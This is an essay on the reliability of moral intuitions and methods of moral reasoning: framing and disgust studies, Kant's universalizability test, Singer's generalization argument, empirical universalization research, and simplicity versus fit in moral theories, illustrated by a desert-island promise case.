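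If a person would give opposite answers to a question depending on the order in which questions are asked, one of those answers must be mistaken. So if order decides 20% of judgements, and each order is equally common, at least 10% of all judgements are mistaken. The other 80% would be the same in either order, but they could still be wrong.

Demaree-Cotton also leaves out the disease problem and others like it, because in these people are asked what they would choose instead of what is morally right. By her method, 47% of the philosophers' answers to the disease problem would have depended on the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count these answers as moral judgements because other people's lives depend on the choice. It is hard to see what else the philosophers could have based their answers on, but people may well answer "which would you choose?" less carefully than "which is right?"

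Outside the laboratory, several influences may act on a person at once. If three of them acted independently and each determined 20% of judgements, only about half of judgements would be unaffected by any of them. Demaree-Cotton knew of no study of how such influences combine. She cites research from outside ethics in which framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes, so she expects everyday moral convictions to be more stable than judgements about trolley problems. A person's belief that torturing a child is wrong, for example, is unlikely to depend on what they read a minute earlier. This is reassuring about intuition in general, but people rarely need a method to settle such easy questions.

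*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) points out that framing can change the strength of an intuition even when the verdict stays the same. This matters when someone must choose between two conflicting intuitions, since they will usually give up the weaker one.

### Disgust

Disgust offers a cleaner test of emotion's influence, because a bad smell is no evidence that someone else's act was wrong. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, such as "often". The participants then judged wrongdoing more harshly if the description contained that word. In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues reported similar results with a fart spray. They also found that a filthy desk and a toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting* led to harsher judgments, but only among people who pay close attention to their own bodies.

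Later experiments often failed to find that disgust makes moral judgements harsher. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with roughly 5,000 participants in total. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which would make the average disgusted participant harsher than about 54% of the comparison group. The average effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers had trouble publishing negative results or did not try. After a statistical correction for missing studies, the estimate fell to −0.01. The correction relies on guesses about what those studies found, so it cannot prove that the effect is zero. But Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws.

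Schnall had also reported that people who washed their hands after watching a disgusting film made less harsh moral judgments than people who did not. A direct replication with a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size found no difference.

People who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23. The correlation does not show that disgust causes the harshness. Landy and Goodwin suggest that harsh judges may notice more of other people's bad hygiene, and so feel disgusted more often. Mancini (2025) describes the wider debate about disgust and morality as unresolved, including whether "moral disgust" is physical disgust or just a way of talking. But there is now very little support for the claim that feeling disgust at something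 unrelated makes people's moral judgments harsher.

### Reasons that come afterwards

Haidt holds that moral intuitions usually come first and that people find reasons for them afterwards. His best-known evidence is what he calls moral dumbfounding. In one of his stories, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, with contraception, and neither is harmed. Many people condemn them and give reasons that the story rules out, such as the danger to any child they conceive. When an interviewer points this out, they drop the reasons but still condemn the pair.

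Edward Royzman and colleagues reply that many of these people do not believe the act would be harmless. If so, they do have a reason for their verdict, and the interviewer has merely told them to ignore it. Two of Royzman's other studies, which Landy and Goodwin describe, also suggest that beliefs about harm matter more than Haidt allows. In one, participants considered dilemmas in which somebody must commit incest to prevent a serious harm. Their beliefs about which option would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than their disgust and sympathy did. In the other, participants judged a dinner guest who spits into a napkin. Their beliefs about whether anyone was negatively affected predicted their verdicts better than how disgusting they found it.

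Even if dumbfounding is common, it is a weak objection to intuition, because people do not infer their intuitions from other beliefs and so may well be unable to say what supports them. It would be more worrying if people chose their general principles to fit judgements that had shifted for no good reason.

The order in which some philosophers see moral cases may affect which principles they endorse. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case before the footbridge case later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the footbridge case first. When he and Cushman arranged a second pair of cases to push in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. All the philosophers had seen every case before they were asked about the doctrine.

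The 2015 study did not replicate this result. In it, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second. Only 66 of them were both unfamiliar with the earlier research and tested in conditions close to the original ones, so the failure to replicate is not decisive. But the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts on cases.

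### When a cause is a reason for doubt

All moral judgements have causes, so a psychological explanation of an intuition is not yet a reason to distrust it. To get from an experiment to distrust, one needs an argument like this:

1. Changing a certain factor changes people's intuition about a case.
2. That factor is morally irrelevant.
3. So some of those intuitions are mistaken.
4. The factor changes the intuition often enough to make it unreliable.
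5. So people should not rely on that intuition without further support.

Experiments can support the first and fourth steps. The second is a moral claim that quite possibly rests on an intuition, so it is hard to use experiments to discredit all moral intuitions at once.

Order is the clearest case of an irrelevant factor, since whether one may divert a trolley cannot depend on which story one read first. The philosopher Sam Rickless suggested in reply to Schwitzgebel that order may change which features of a case people notice. Someone who has just considered the push may notice that throwing the switch is also something one does to a person, which could be relevant. This would explain the shift but hardly justify it, because two people who have read both stories have the same facts and should not still disagree because of which story came first.

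Differences in how the same outcome is described are also irrelevant, provided that readers take the descriptions to mean the same thing. An unrelated bad smell is just as irrelevant, but it has little or no effect on moral judgments, so the argument fails in that case.

Physical contact has a strong and widespread effect on moral judgments, but people disagree about whether it matters morally. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked directly, about six in ten philosophers said that harming one person to help several is neither better nor worse when done in a personal, face-to-face way. If they are right, it is a mistake to judge the push and the trapdoor differently. A defender of the intuition could answer that the general question is too abstract to settle the matter, or that willingness to use one's own hands reveals something about the person.

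A similar dispute concerns who performs the act. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used a story in which a traveller can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53% thought that "Jim" was obliged to shoot, but only 19% thought so when the traveller was "you". Among philosophers, the figure rose from 9% for Jim to 36% for "you". Sinnott-Armstrong regards the change of person as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities, and about how the killing would affect them, that they don't know about Jim. But this doesn't easily explain why the two groups shifted in opposite directions, unless philosophers differ from other people in some way that bears on whether they should shoot.

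Greene has another argument, which does not depend on finding an irrelevant factor. As the lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* reconstruct it, fast processes trade accuracy for speed and work well enough only in a limited range of circumstances. They are therefore likely to go wrong on unfamiliar problems, those with which we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. The argument works only if the dual-process account is true and we have a way to tell which problems are unfamiliar, which nobody yet has. Peter Railton has questioned whether fast processes must be unreliable in new circumstances.

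It is unclear whether the desert island survivor should worry about Greene's argument, because keeping a promise is a familiar moral problem but deciding what to do with a dead man's gold is not. Order and wording are a more practical concern. He planned to test his intuition by imagining other promises, such as to sink the gold at sea or to give it to the dead man's daughter. If he starts with the daughter, his strong sense of obligation may carry over to the jockey club promise, but it may not if he starts with the sea. None of these experiments used such cases, so he cannot know which way he would lean. But he can consider the cases in both orders, and describe his choice both as breaking his word to a dying man and as buying a hospital an X-ray machine. If his verdict changes, he has good reason not to rely on it. Otherwise he has ruled out two sources of error, though he may still be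 wrong.

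## Universality as a test of moral rules

Methods that rely on meta-rules examine the rule behind an action. The survivor on the desert island, for example, could examine the rule he would be following if he broke his promise, rather than ask how wrong breaking it seems. The best-known meta-rule is universalizability, which requires that a judgement about one case hold for every case alike in its relevant features. If the survivor may give the gold to the hospital, so may anyone else in a position like his. This requirement seems almost too obvious to be useful, but philosophers have used the same name for much stronger ones.

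### Three demands

J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), distinguished three stages of universalization. At the first stage, a moral rule may not contain proper names or words such as "I" that pick out an individual, so "Everyone must keep promises except me" fails. But a person can still propose a rule that favours his own type, as when a healthy man proposes that nobody need help the sick.

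At the second stage, the healthy man must put himself in the other person's place and ask whether he would still accept his rule if he were ill and nobody were obliged to help him. He will probably withdraw it, even though it contained no names.

When the survivor imagines himself in the dying man's place, however, he keeps his own tastes and ideals. Suppose he despises horse racing and proposes that nobody need keep a promise to benefit a jockey club. He imagines being a dying man who also despises racing, so he doesn't mind if his friend breaks the promise. At Mackie's third stage, the survivor must take on the dying man's tastes and ideals too, and look for a rule acceptable from both points of view. He then has to consider how much the club mattered to the dying man.

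The ban on names is the easiest of these demands to defend. Someone who calls an act wrong when others do it but right when he does it, and can point to no difference except who he is, hardly seems to be making a moral judgement. Someone who refuses to adopt other people's tastes, by contrast, may be narrow-minded but does not seem to misuse the word "ought". R. M. Hare, however, thought that the logic of moral words leads to a kind of utilitarianism. In *Rights, utility, and universalization*, Mackie (1984) objected that Hare's theory adds up people's preferences and so fails to respect that they are separate persons.

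### Kant's test, step by step

Kant's test doesn't match any of Mackie's stages exactly, because it is about what would happen to a person's plan if everyone adopted it. According to the formula that *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions* (2014) quotes, one should act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to be a universal law. The test has four steps:

1. State the maxim, meaning the principle on which the person would act. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* gives its typical form as "When you are in circumstances C, do F in order to achieve E."
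2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on this maxim.
3. Ask whether such a world is conceivable with oneself acting on the maxim in it. If not, there is a contradiction in conception, and acting on the maxim violates a "perfect" duty, one that leaves no latitude.
4. If the world is conceivable, ask whether one can will it. If not, there is a contradiction in will, and the maxim violates an "imperfect" duty, such as the duty to help others, which leaves some choice about when and how much.

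A maxim that passes both checks is permissible.

The standard example comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. A man needs to borrow money. He knows that he will never be able to repay it, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. His maxim is to borrow when he is short of money by promising repayment that he knows will never come. If everyone did this, lenders would know that such promises were worthless and would stop lending. The man could not get his loan in that world, so his maxim fails at the third step. Kant's objection is that the plan works only if other people do not do the same, rather than that the loss of trust would be unfortunate.

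On this reading, defended by Christine Korsgaard, a contradiction in conception arises when a maxim would defeat its own purpose if everyone acted on it. Philosophers still dispute whether Kant meant this, and his argument against suicide seems to need a different kind of contradiction. As presented in *Kant's four examples of how to apply the categorical imperative*, the argument is that a system of nature would contradict itself if it used self-love, a feeling whose function is to improve life, to destroy life. This depends on feelings having natural purposes, which a modern reader may well not believe.

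Kant's example of a contradiction in will is a prosperous man who decides never to help anyone in difficulty. A world of such people could exist, but he cannot will it, because he will sometimes need help himself.

The island promise is harder to test because the survivor, unlike the borrower, presumably meant what he said. His maxim might be "When I have made a secret promise to someone who has since died, and breaking it would do more good, I will break it." In Smart's story, secrecy protects general trust in promises. If everyone acted on this maxim, each breach might stay secret, but dying people would know about the practice and stop relying on such promises. If the dying man gave the survivor control of the gold because of the promise, the survivor would have no gold to give to the hospital in the universalized world, and his maxim fails. If he would have controlled the gold anyway,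 there is no contradiction in conception.

He must then ask whether he can will such a world, knowing that he too will die, perhaps leaving a last request. Someone like Smart could sincerely reply that he would be glad for a hospital to get his money. A Kantian might answer that any rational person needs to be able to rely on other people's promises, whatever his purposes. But Smart could accept this about promises in general and still make an exception for promises to the dead.

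### Where the test goes wrong

Some harmless maxims fail the universality test. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) mentions the maxim "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th". If everyone tried this, the banks would run out of cash, but emptying one's account isn't wrong. Similarly, a maxim of playing tennis on Sunday morning, when the courts are empty, fails because the courts would fill up if everyone adopted it. The paper proposes stating such maxims properly, for instance by adding a condition. The tennis player probably intends to play at a quiet time and would choose another if Sundays became busy, and everyone can act on that intention. The paper also claims that these additions do not let wicked maxims pass the test. The proposal seems right about tennis, but people with bad intentions can add conditions to their maxims too.

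Some wicked maxims pass at least the third step. A man who beats up anyone who annoys him does not depend on trust, and a world where everyone does the same is easy to conceive. Kantians can reply that he cannot will such a world, because he needs an uninjured body for almost anything else he wants to do. But this makes the duty not to assault people an imperfect one, and nobody thinks we have latitude about whom to assault. Korsgaard has a better reply for some cases. Someone who kills a rival to get his job wants to keep the job, and he could not count on keeping it if everyone killed for jobs, so his maxim fails the third step. Her reply does not cover a man who only wants to hurt somebody.

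A motorist in France might argue that he may drive on the left, because traffic would flow well if everyone did. But he has left out the most important circumstance, which is that everyone else drives on the right. His real plan is to drive on the opposite side from everyone else, and not everyone can do that.

The replies about tennis and driving both restate the maxim, so the verdict seems to depend on how one describes the act. The lying borrower can exploit this by limiting his maxim to borrowing from one particular neighbour on 14 March. Hardly anyone else will ever be in a position to do that, so lending in general would survive. Kantians can answer that if everyone acts on this maxim, the neighbour will know about it and be careful with his money that day. Adding details therefore doesn't help a plan pass the test if it depends on deceiving someone, but it may help a plan that doesn't,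 such as stealing from an unlocked car with a certain number plate.

Onora O'Neill has given a more general answer, that a maxim is the principle a person really acts on, not just any description that fits the act. If the borrower would have gone to a different neighbour on a different day, neither the neighbour nor the date belongs in his maxim. This is the best reply to the problem because it lets us check any detail by asking whether the person would still act without it.

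A drawback of testing the principle a person acts on is that the test judges their thinking as well as their actions. Suppose two survivors each break a secret promise to a dead man and give the same gold to the same hospital. One acts on a narrow principle about secret promises to the dead, which may pass the test. The other keeps his word only when he likes the results. If everyone did that, nobody could rely on a promise, so his maxim fails. Kantians may accept this difference because they care about the principles people act on, but it is less satisfying to someone who only wants to know where the gold should go.

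Hegel complained that the whole test was empty. *Why positive duties cannot be derived from Kant’s Formula of Universal Law* argues that he was at least half right, because even if the test can forbid things, it cannot require anything. If the maxim of never helping anyone fails the test, a person must not adopt it. But it doesn't follow that she must adopt a maxim of helping, since she might have no policy on the matter at all.

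### What if everyone did that?

In everyday arguments about universality, people usually ask how bad the results would be if everyone did the same, rather than looking for a contradiction. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* describes Molly, who supports a candidate, Stephen, but stays home because her vote will not affect the result. Many people would ask her what would happen if all of Stephen's supporters stayed home.

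Marcus Singer turned this question into an argument in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961):

1. If it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, then not everyone ought to do it.
2. If not everyone ought to do it, then nobody ought to do it without a special reason.
3. So if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, nobody ought to do it without a special reason.

The argument seems to forbid acceptable choices, such as becoming a dentist. If everyone became a dentist, the result would be disastrous because nobody would grow food. Singer therefore excluded cases where it would also be bad if nobody did the act. Dentistry is one such case, because a world without dentists would be bad.

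Thresholds cause more trouble for the universality test. Suppose 100 people live around a lawn, and anyone who cuts across it saves time worth 1 point. The grass survives 30 crossings a day, but the 31st kills it, and each resident then loses 10 points, for a total loss of 1,000.

| Others who cross that day | Effect of one more crossing |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1 |
| 30 | 1 − 1,000 = −999 |
| 60 | +1 |

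If all 100 people cross, the total is 100 − 1,000 = −900, so by Singer's argument, anyone who crosses without a special reason acts wrongly. But a person who crosses alone does no harm, and it is better for 30 people to cross than for no one to cross.

One could describe the act more fully, as crossing when fewer than 30 others do, which everyone could do safely. But then asking what would happen if everyone did it gives the same answer as asking what one crossing would actually do. David Lyons argued in 1965 that this always happens once the description includes everything relevant, including what other people are doing. Other philosophers have replied with threshold cases in which they think the two questions still have different answers. If Lyons is right, Singer must either leave out what others do, and so condemn harmless acts, or include it, which makes asking about everyone redundant.

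In real life the resident seldom knows how many others will cross. If her chance of being the 31st is more than one in 1,000, the expected damage is greater than her gain, and ordinary reasoning about consequences is enough to show that she should walk round. Singer's argument makes a difference only when she knows that she will do no harm. Even then, some people would call it unfair for her to cross, because she is taking a liberty that she could not allow to everyone. They may be right, but in that case crossing is wrong because it is unfair, and the imagined dead lawn only illustrates the unfairness.

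### When people actually universalize

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, used cases of this kind to test whether people universalize. In their main story, 20 people on holiday fish in the same lake, and a powerful new hook becomes available. If fewer than three people start using it, the fish will be fine, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others don't want to catch more fish, while in the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided against it because they are worried about the fish.

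John's act has the same harmless effects in both versions. Of roughly 600 participants, 76% of those who read the first version found the act acceptable, compared with 44% of those who read the second.

Levine and colleagues think that people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do something, and not what would happen if everyone did it. This deals with dentistry, because most people who feel free to become dentists don't want to. They express the idea as a formula:

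P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here *n* is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, U(*n*) is the total welfare if they all did, and U(0) is the total welfare if nobody did. τ measures how strongly the difference between U(*n*) and U(0) affects the judgement, and β measures any general leaning towards approval or disapproval. The worse things would go if everyone interested did the act, the less likely people are to find it acceptable.

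Participants might instead have inferred from the others' restraint that there was a social norm against the hook. A further experiment tested this by having the others avoid the hook out of attachment to traditional fishing, without knowing of any danger. John's act was accepted by 51% of participants when more than five hooks would destroy the fish, compared with 93% when no number of hooks would do any harm, although the others held back just as much in both cases.

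In another variation, John runs a tour boat. A new motor oil would increase his profits, but the fish would die out if too many people used it. John doesn't need the fish, so his plan would work equally well if everyone used the oil. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, there is therefore no contradiction in conception. Acceptance of his using the oil still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen also wanted it. Participants were apparently thinking about everyone's welfare, which is closer to Singer than to Kant. John also gains nothing from the others' restraint in this case, which counts against the explanation that people blame him for profiting from it.

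People use this explanation for some wrongs more than for others. Levine and colleagues offered participants several explanations of why an act was wrong. Participants accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses to threshold cases, 29% of responses to unfair acts, and 52% of responses to acts such as hitting someone. For acts such as hitting, however, 90% of responses accepted the simpler explanation that the act harmed someone.

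Even in threshold cases, most people do not seem to universalize. One experiment asked each participant about six different numbers of interested people. 55% always accepted John's act, 18% never did, and only 27% changed their answers, mostly where the number passed the danger point. Half of the 700 people recruited failed control questions and were excluded, so these figures describe people who understood and accepted a rather artificial story.

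The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that only adults could reason like this, and usually only after studying philosophy. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. The children were less likely to approve if everyone else wanted rocks too, even though no one else would take any. The effect was small. Of the 180 children who heard both versions, 79% gave the same answer twice, 14% changed their answer in the predicted direction and 6% in the opposite direction.

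In all these stories, participants were told what would happen if many people did the same thing. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) left participants to work this out themselves. They showed people 39 animated scenes in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue to reach it faster. A computer simulation estimated what would happen if all eight did so. A model using four measures of the actual results, such as harm to the others, correlated at 0.84 with the average moral judgement. Adding the simulated results raised the correlation to 0.89. The simulation also helped to predict the individual judgements of 64% of participants. The two studies measured universalizing differently, so this does not show that it is more common in queues than by lakes.

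The improvement is modest, and a correlation cannot show that people mentally ran anything like the simulation. They probably could have, since a separate group of participants estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to leave the queue, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the simulation.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) suggests that universalizing is a slow mental process because it takes effort and a lot of information. If so, slow thinking does not always favour the act with the better results, although Greene's account of the footbridge case might lead one to expect that it does. People who universalize condemn John's hook even though it does only good. Effort may not fully explain when people universalize, since *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computing capacity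 alone does not determine which kind of moral thinking people use.

Levine and colleagues do not know how people choose between different descriptions of the same act. John's use of the hook could fall under the rule that everyone may use it, or the rule that everyone named John may. The survivor has the same difficulty in counting the people who would like to do what he is considering. Very few people will ever control a dead friend's gold after being rescued from an island, but a great many have made a promise to someone who has since died and would find it convenient to forget it.

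### Winch's objection

All of these tests assume that what is right for one person is right for anyone in the same situation. Peter Winch denied this in 1965, using Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, which is set on a British warship in 1797, soon after two naval mutinies. An officer named Claggart falsely accuses Budd, a sailor, of inciting mutiny. Budd's stammer prevents him from answering, so he strikes Claggart and kills him. The penalty is death, and Captain Vere condemns Budd although he considers him innocent.

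*A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* explains that Winch concluded he could not have condemned Budd in Vere's situation. Many moral realists would say that either Winch or Vere must therefore be mistaken. Winch thought both could be right, because what a person ought to do may depend on what he finds morally possible. According to Bessemans (2012) in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, Winch was arguing against Sidgwick, who held that the agent's own nature makes no difference.

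A defender of universalizability can add the agent's character to the relevant features of the case. The judgement then becomes that anyone who thinks as hard as Vere did, and finds that he cannot acquit, ought to condemn. This judgement is universal, but it is almost useless as a test, because a person cannot apply it until he has found out what he can and cannot do. Winch could accept it without giving up anything important.

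*On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) replies that we face such dilemmas only when moral theory has failed to provide an answer, so they do not show that moral questions are independent of theory. Bessemans agrees with Winch that the agent's character matters, but finds his judgement about the case inconsistent. Budd might also reasonably object that whether he hangs should not depend on which captain he serves under.

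Sidgwick would have told two survivors who disagreed about the gold to stay neutral for the time being. Winch's view allows that neither is mistaken, and that each should do what he finds he must. This view seems less plausible for a promise than for a captain's verdict, because people ask for promises partly so that what happens later will not depend on the promiser's character.

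## Simplicity as a reason to prefer a moral theory

Suppose the desert island survivor adopts the rule "keep every promise, except a secret one made to a dying man on an island smaller than ten square miles." The rule contains no proper names, so it passes the first of Mackie's three stages. If the survivor is like Smart, he can also imagine being the dying man and still accept it. O'Neill would remove any detail the survivor doesn't really act on, but a sufficiently odd person could act on this one. The island's size has nothing to do with the promise, but universality alone doesn't rule out an exception based on it.

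Anyone who wants moral rules to be simple has a reason to reject the exception, since it makes the rule longer and explains nothing. But simplicity isn't enough to recommend a theory, because a rule that gives disputed gold to the person whose name comes first in the alphabet is about as simple as a rule can be. It is harder to say whether a simpler theory can deserve more belief than a complicated one that fits people's moral judgements better.

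### What can be simple

In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao calls a set of basic principles simple if it is small and uses few basic moral concepts. Utilitarianism and Kant's ethics are both very simple by this standard, since each has one basic principle.

However, the number of principles is easy to manipulate. A rule to keep promises except in forty listed situations counts as a single principle. A theory with two short principles and a weight for each can also look simple, even though the weights change from case to case. One can count principles, exceptions and adjustable weights together by measuring the length of the theory's shortest complete statement.

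### Overfitting

The best argument for giving up some fit in exchange for simplicity comes from statistics. A scientist who has measured something *n* times can always find an equation with *n* adjustable numbers whose curve passes through every point, including the measurements that are wrong. The curve will almost certainly miss the next measurements, and adding more adjustable numbers to fit them may make it swing even more wildly. Scientists call this overfitting, and they avoid it by choosing a less flexible curve that misses some of the points. They can then see which points lie far from the curve and may be mistakes, which they couldn't do if the curve passed through every point.

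In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Williamson argues that philosophers overfit too. They treat verdicts on imagined cases as data, and often reject a theory because it conflicts with one verdict. Each verdict may well be right, but a large collection almost certainly contains errors. If one verdict in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, 20 verdicts have about a 12% chance of all being right, and 100 have about a 1 in 38,000 chance. Williamson doubts that more care would help much, because many errors come from mental shortcuts that nearly everyone uses, and someone who re-examines her verdict may just apply the same shortcut more carefully.

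One of Williamson's main examples is the attempt to define knowledge. Philosophers kept adding clauses to the definition to deal with counterexamples, and each new version met another counterexample. Williamson wants philosophers to give somewhat more weight to simplicity, and to trust data somewhat less when fitting it would complicate a theory. He does not think this rescues every simple theory. The old definition of knowledge as justified true belief is short, but he rejects it on several grounds.

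Greco (2025) points out that the case studies in Timothy Williamson's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* come from metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language. Even in these fields, not everyone accepts the charge that theorists just add the data to their theories. A commenter on the blog Leiter Reports (2025) called it a very rough description of work on language.

One might also object that some computer programs recognize faces and predict text extremely well despite having an almost unlimited number of adjustable parameters. Williamson replies that these programs learn from vast and mostly accurate data. A program trained on people's verdicts about imagined cases might predict their next verdict, but it would reproduce their mistakes without identifying them.

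### Overfitting in ethics

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers applies the argument to ethics, where the trolley problem is an obvious candidate for overfitting. The index of one of Frances Kamm's books lists 25 trolley cases, many with variations. In a case from another of her books, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five people, and the diverted trolley will hit another person, which will stop the tractor. A philosopher who adds a clause to her principle to get the answer that seems right about the tractor may be fitting the principle to a mistaken intuition.

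Powers also considers Kant, who held that one must always treat humanity in any person as an end, never merely as a means, but accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers does not claim to know how Kant reasoned. But a theory that combines these views looks overfitted, because it adds a special clause to a general principle to match what people around Kant thought about marriage.

A preference for simplicity probably would not have exposed this mistake. Random errors scatter around a simple curve, but a prejudice shifts many judgements in the same direction. Many of Kant's contemporaries held similar opinions about women's property, education and place in public life, and one short clause about the superiority of men fits all of those opinions. Nye's aristocrat likewise had a principle about gentlemen that fitted most of his intuitions. Simplicity helps people identify isolated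 errors, but they need some other way to find errors that are consistent with each other.

Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between theories that are equal in every other relevant respect, so it can never justify accepting a theory that fits the data less well. But Powers also recommends revising theories mainly in response to cases that a simple rule, such as "harm one to save many", can generate. This has a similar effect, because the tractor case seems to need a more complicated rule, and a theory that mishandles it may therefore not need revision. Powers admits that some odd cases could be very important for other reasons.

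A particularist might reply that prediction is the wrong goal for a moral theory, because we can't check the theory the way we check a weather forecast by looking at the sky. Overfitting does no harm if she only wants a record of the verdicts she has already reached, but people mostly need a method for the cases they have not yet settled.

### An invented example

One can put numbers on the trade between simplicity and fit by measuring theories in bits, the zeros and ones that computers use. The following example is invented. Stating a basic principle takes 10 bits. Whenever the principles conflict with the verdict people actually hold, the statement must list that case as an exception, and picking out one case from *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. A theory with *p* principles and *e* exceptions therefore has the length

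L = 10p + e × log₂ N

and the shortest theory wins.

| Cases | Principles | Exceptions | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 10 + 3 × 4.32 ≈ 23 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 30 + 1 × 4.32 ≈ 34 |
| 100 | 1 | 15 | 10 + 15 × 6.64 ≈ 110 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 | 30 + 5 × 6.64 ≈ 63 |

In both collections, the single principle conflicts with 15% of the verdicts and the three principles with 5%. The two extra principles add 20 bits however many cases there are. With 20 cases they remove only two exceptions, which saves less than 20 bits, but with 100 cases they remove ten, which saves more than 20. A preference for short theories can therefore favor several principles over one, and people have moral opinions about far more than 20 cases.

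If every verdict is either "permissible" or "wrong", a bare list of verdicts needs one bit per case, or 20 bits for the small collection and 100 for the large one. Only the three principles applied to 100 cases need fewer bits than the corresponding list. This result may appeal to particularists, but the list gives no verdict on a new case.

The calculation also doesn't show whether an exception is a real exception to the principle or a mistaken judgement. By this calculation, a single awkward case is weak evidence for a new principle, since an exception takes 4 to 7 bits to encode here and a principle takes 10. If the survivor feels that he must send the gold to the jockey club, he should ask how many other promises Smart's theory seems to get wrong.

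### Ross on fitting the facts

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, thought it more important for a moral theory to fit the facts than to be simple: "Loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic." If someone could do equal amounts of good by keeping a promise or by helping a person they had promised nothing, Ross had no doubt that they should keep the promise. A theory on which only the amount of good matters gives them no reason to choose the promise. Ross also rejected the simple view, which he attributed to Kant, that one may never break a promise to relieve distress. He would break a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* contrasts him with Sidgwick, who wanted unity of principle even if it meant revising common sense.

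Ross used "facts" to mean certain moral convictions, which he regarded as knowledge from the start. He thought it as self-evident as anything could be that a promise gives someone a claim on us. This does not adequately answer the overfitting argument, because he was less sure of his verdicts on particular cases. He thought that when duties conflict, even a careful person reaches only a "considered opinion (it is never more)". So one can accept that there are several basic duties, as Ross did, and still suspect that many verdicts about conflicts between them are wrong. His theory gives little help in finding the wrong ones, because it has no fixed weights and can accommodate almost any verdict if one supposes that the winning duty was weightier on that occasion.

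Ross also saw no reason to expect all duties to have the same basis. Zhao offers one, at least for people who believe in moral truths. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together, because they would be very unlikely to write the same words independently. Now suppose that ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, are all wrong. If each kind is right or wrong for its own separate reason, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and all ten are wrong in only one of them. If a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are 20 candidates for that feature, there are at most 20 possible combinations. With these invented numbers, the observed combination is about 50 times as likely if there is a single feature. To still prefer pluralism, someone would have to have found it more than about 50 times as plausible at the start.

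Ross would not accept this calculation's assumption that all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, which implies that there was an even chance that breaking promises was fine. The calculation also assumes that one of the 20 features fits all ten judgements, but Ross's complaint was that no single feature does. Zhao allows for imperfect fit, and concludes only that the case for a simple theory is stronger for people who expected the moral truth to be simple, or who distrust their moral judgements. Hanson similarly argues in *Why Health is not Special* that the more error people expect in their intuitions, the simpler the principles they should prefer, and that broad enough distrust might even lead them to utilitarianism.

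### Adding up factors

If a moral theory recognizes several factors, the obvious way to keep it short is to give each factor a weight and add them up. Shelly Kagan attacked this idea in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he called it the Additive Assumption and thought a common style of argument depended on it.

James Rachels, for example, compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who lets his cousin drown for the same motive. The two seem equally bad, which suggests that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. But one could describe another pair of cases that differ only in this way, where the killing seems much worse. If a single pair can show how much the difference matters everywhere, the two pairs contradict each other. Kagan also asked why the moral factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied.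 *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples of wholes that are not the sum of their parts, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

If Kagan is right, a theory with several factors could become very long. Ten factors that add up need ten weights, but if every combination can have its own effect, there are 1,023 to consider. Someone who values simplicity can start with addition and allow for an interaction only when it removes enough exceptions. This is sensible but doesn't answer Kagan's question, since multiplication would also need only ten weights. Utilitarianism avoids combining different factors, though it still has to add up the well-being of different people.

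### Complex values

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are too complex for any short statement to capture. In his view, evolution gave people many separate desires instead of one aim from which the others follow, and leaving out just one could be disastrous. He imagined an artificial mind that had almost all human values but lacked a dislike of monotony, and so filled the future with one excellent experience repeated for ever.

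If Yudkowsky is right, any short list of what is worth having probably leaves out something important. But a moral principle can refer to people's values without listing them. "Satisfy everyone's preferences, counted equally" is a short principle however complicated the preferences are. The complexity is then in the facts someone must discover to apply it.

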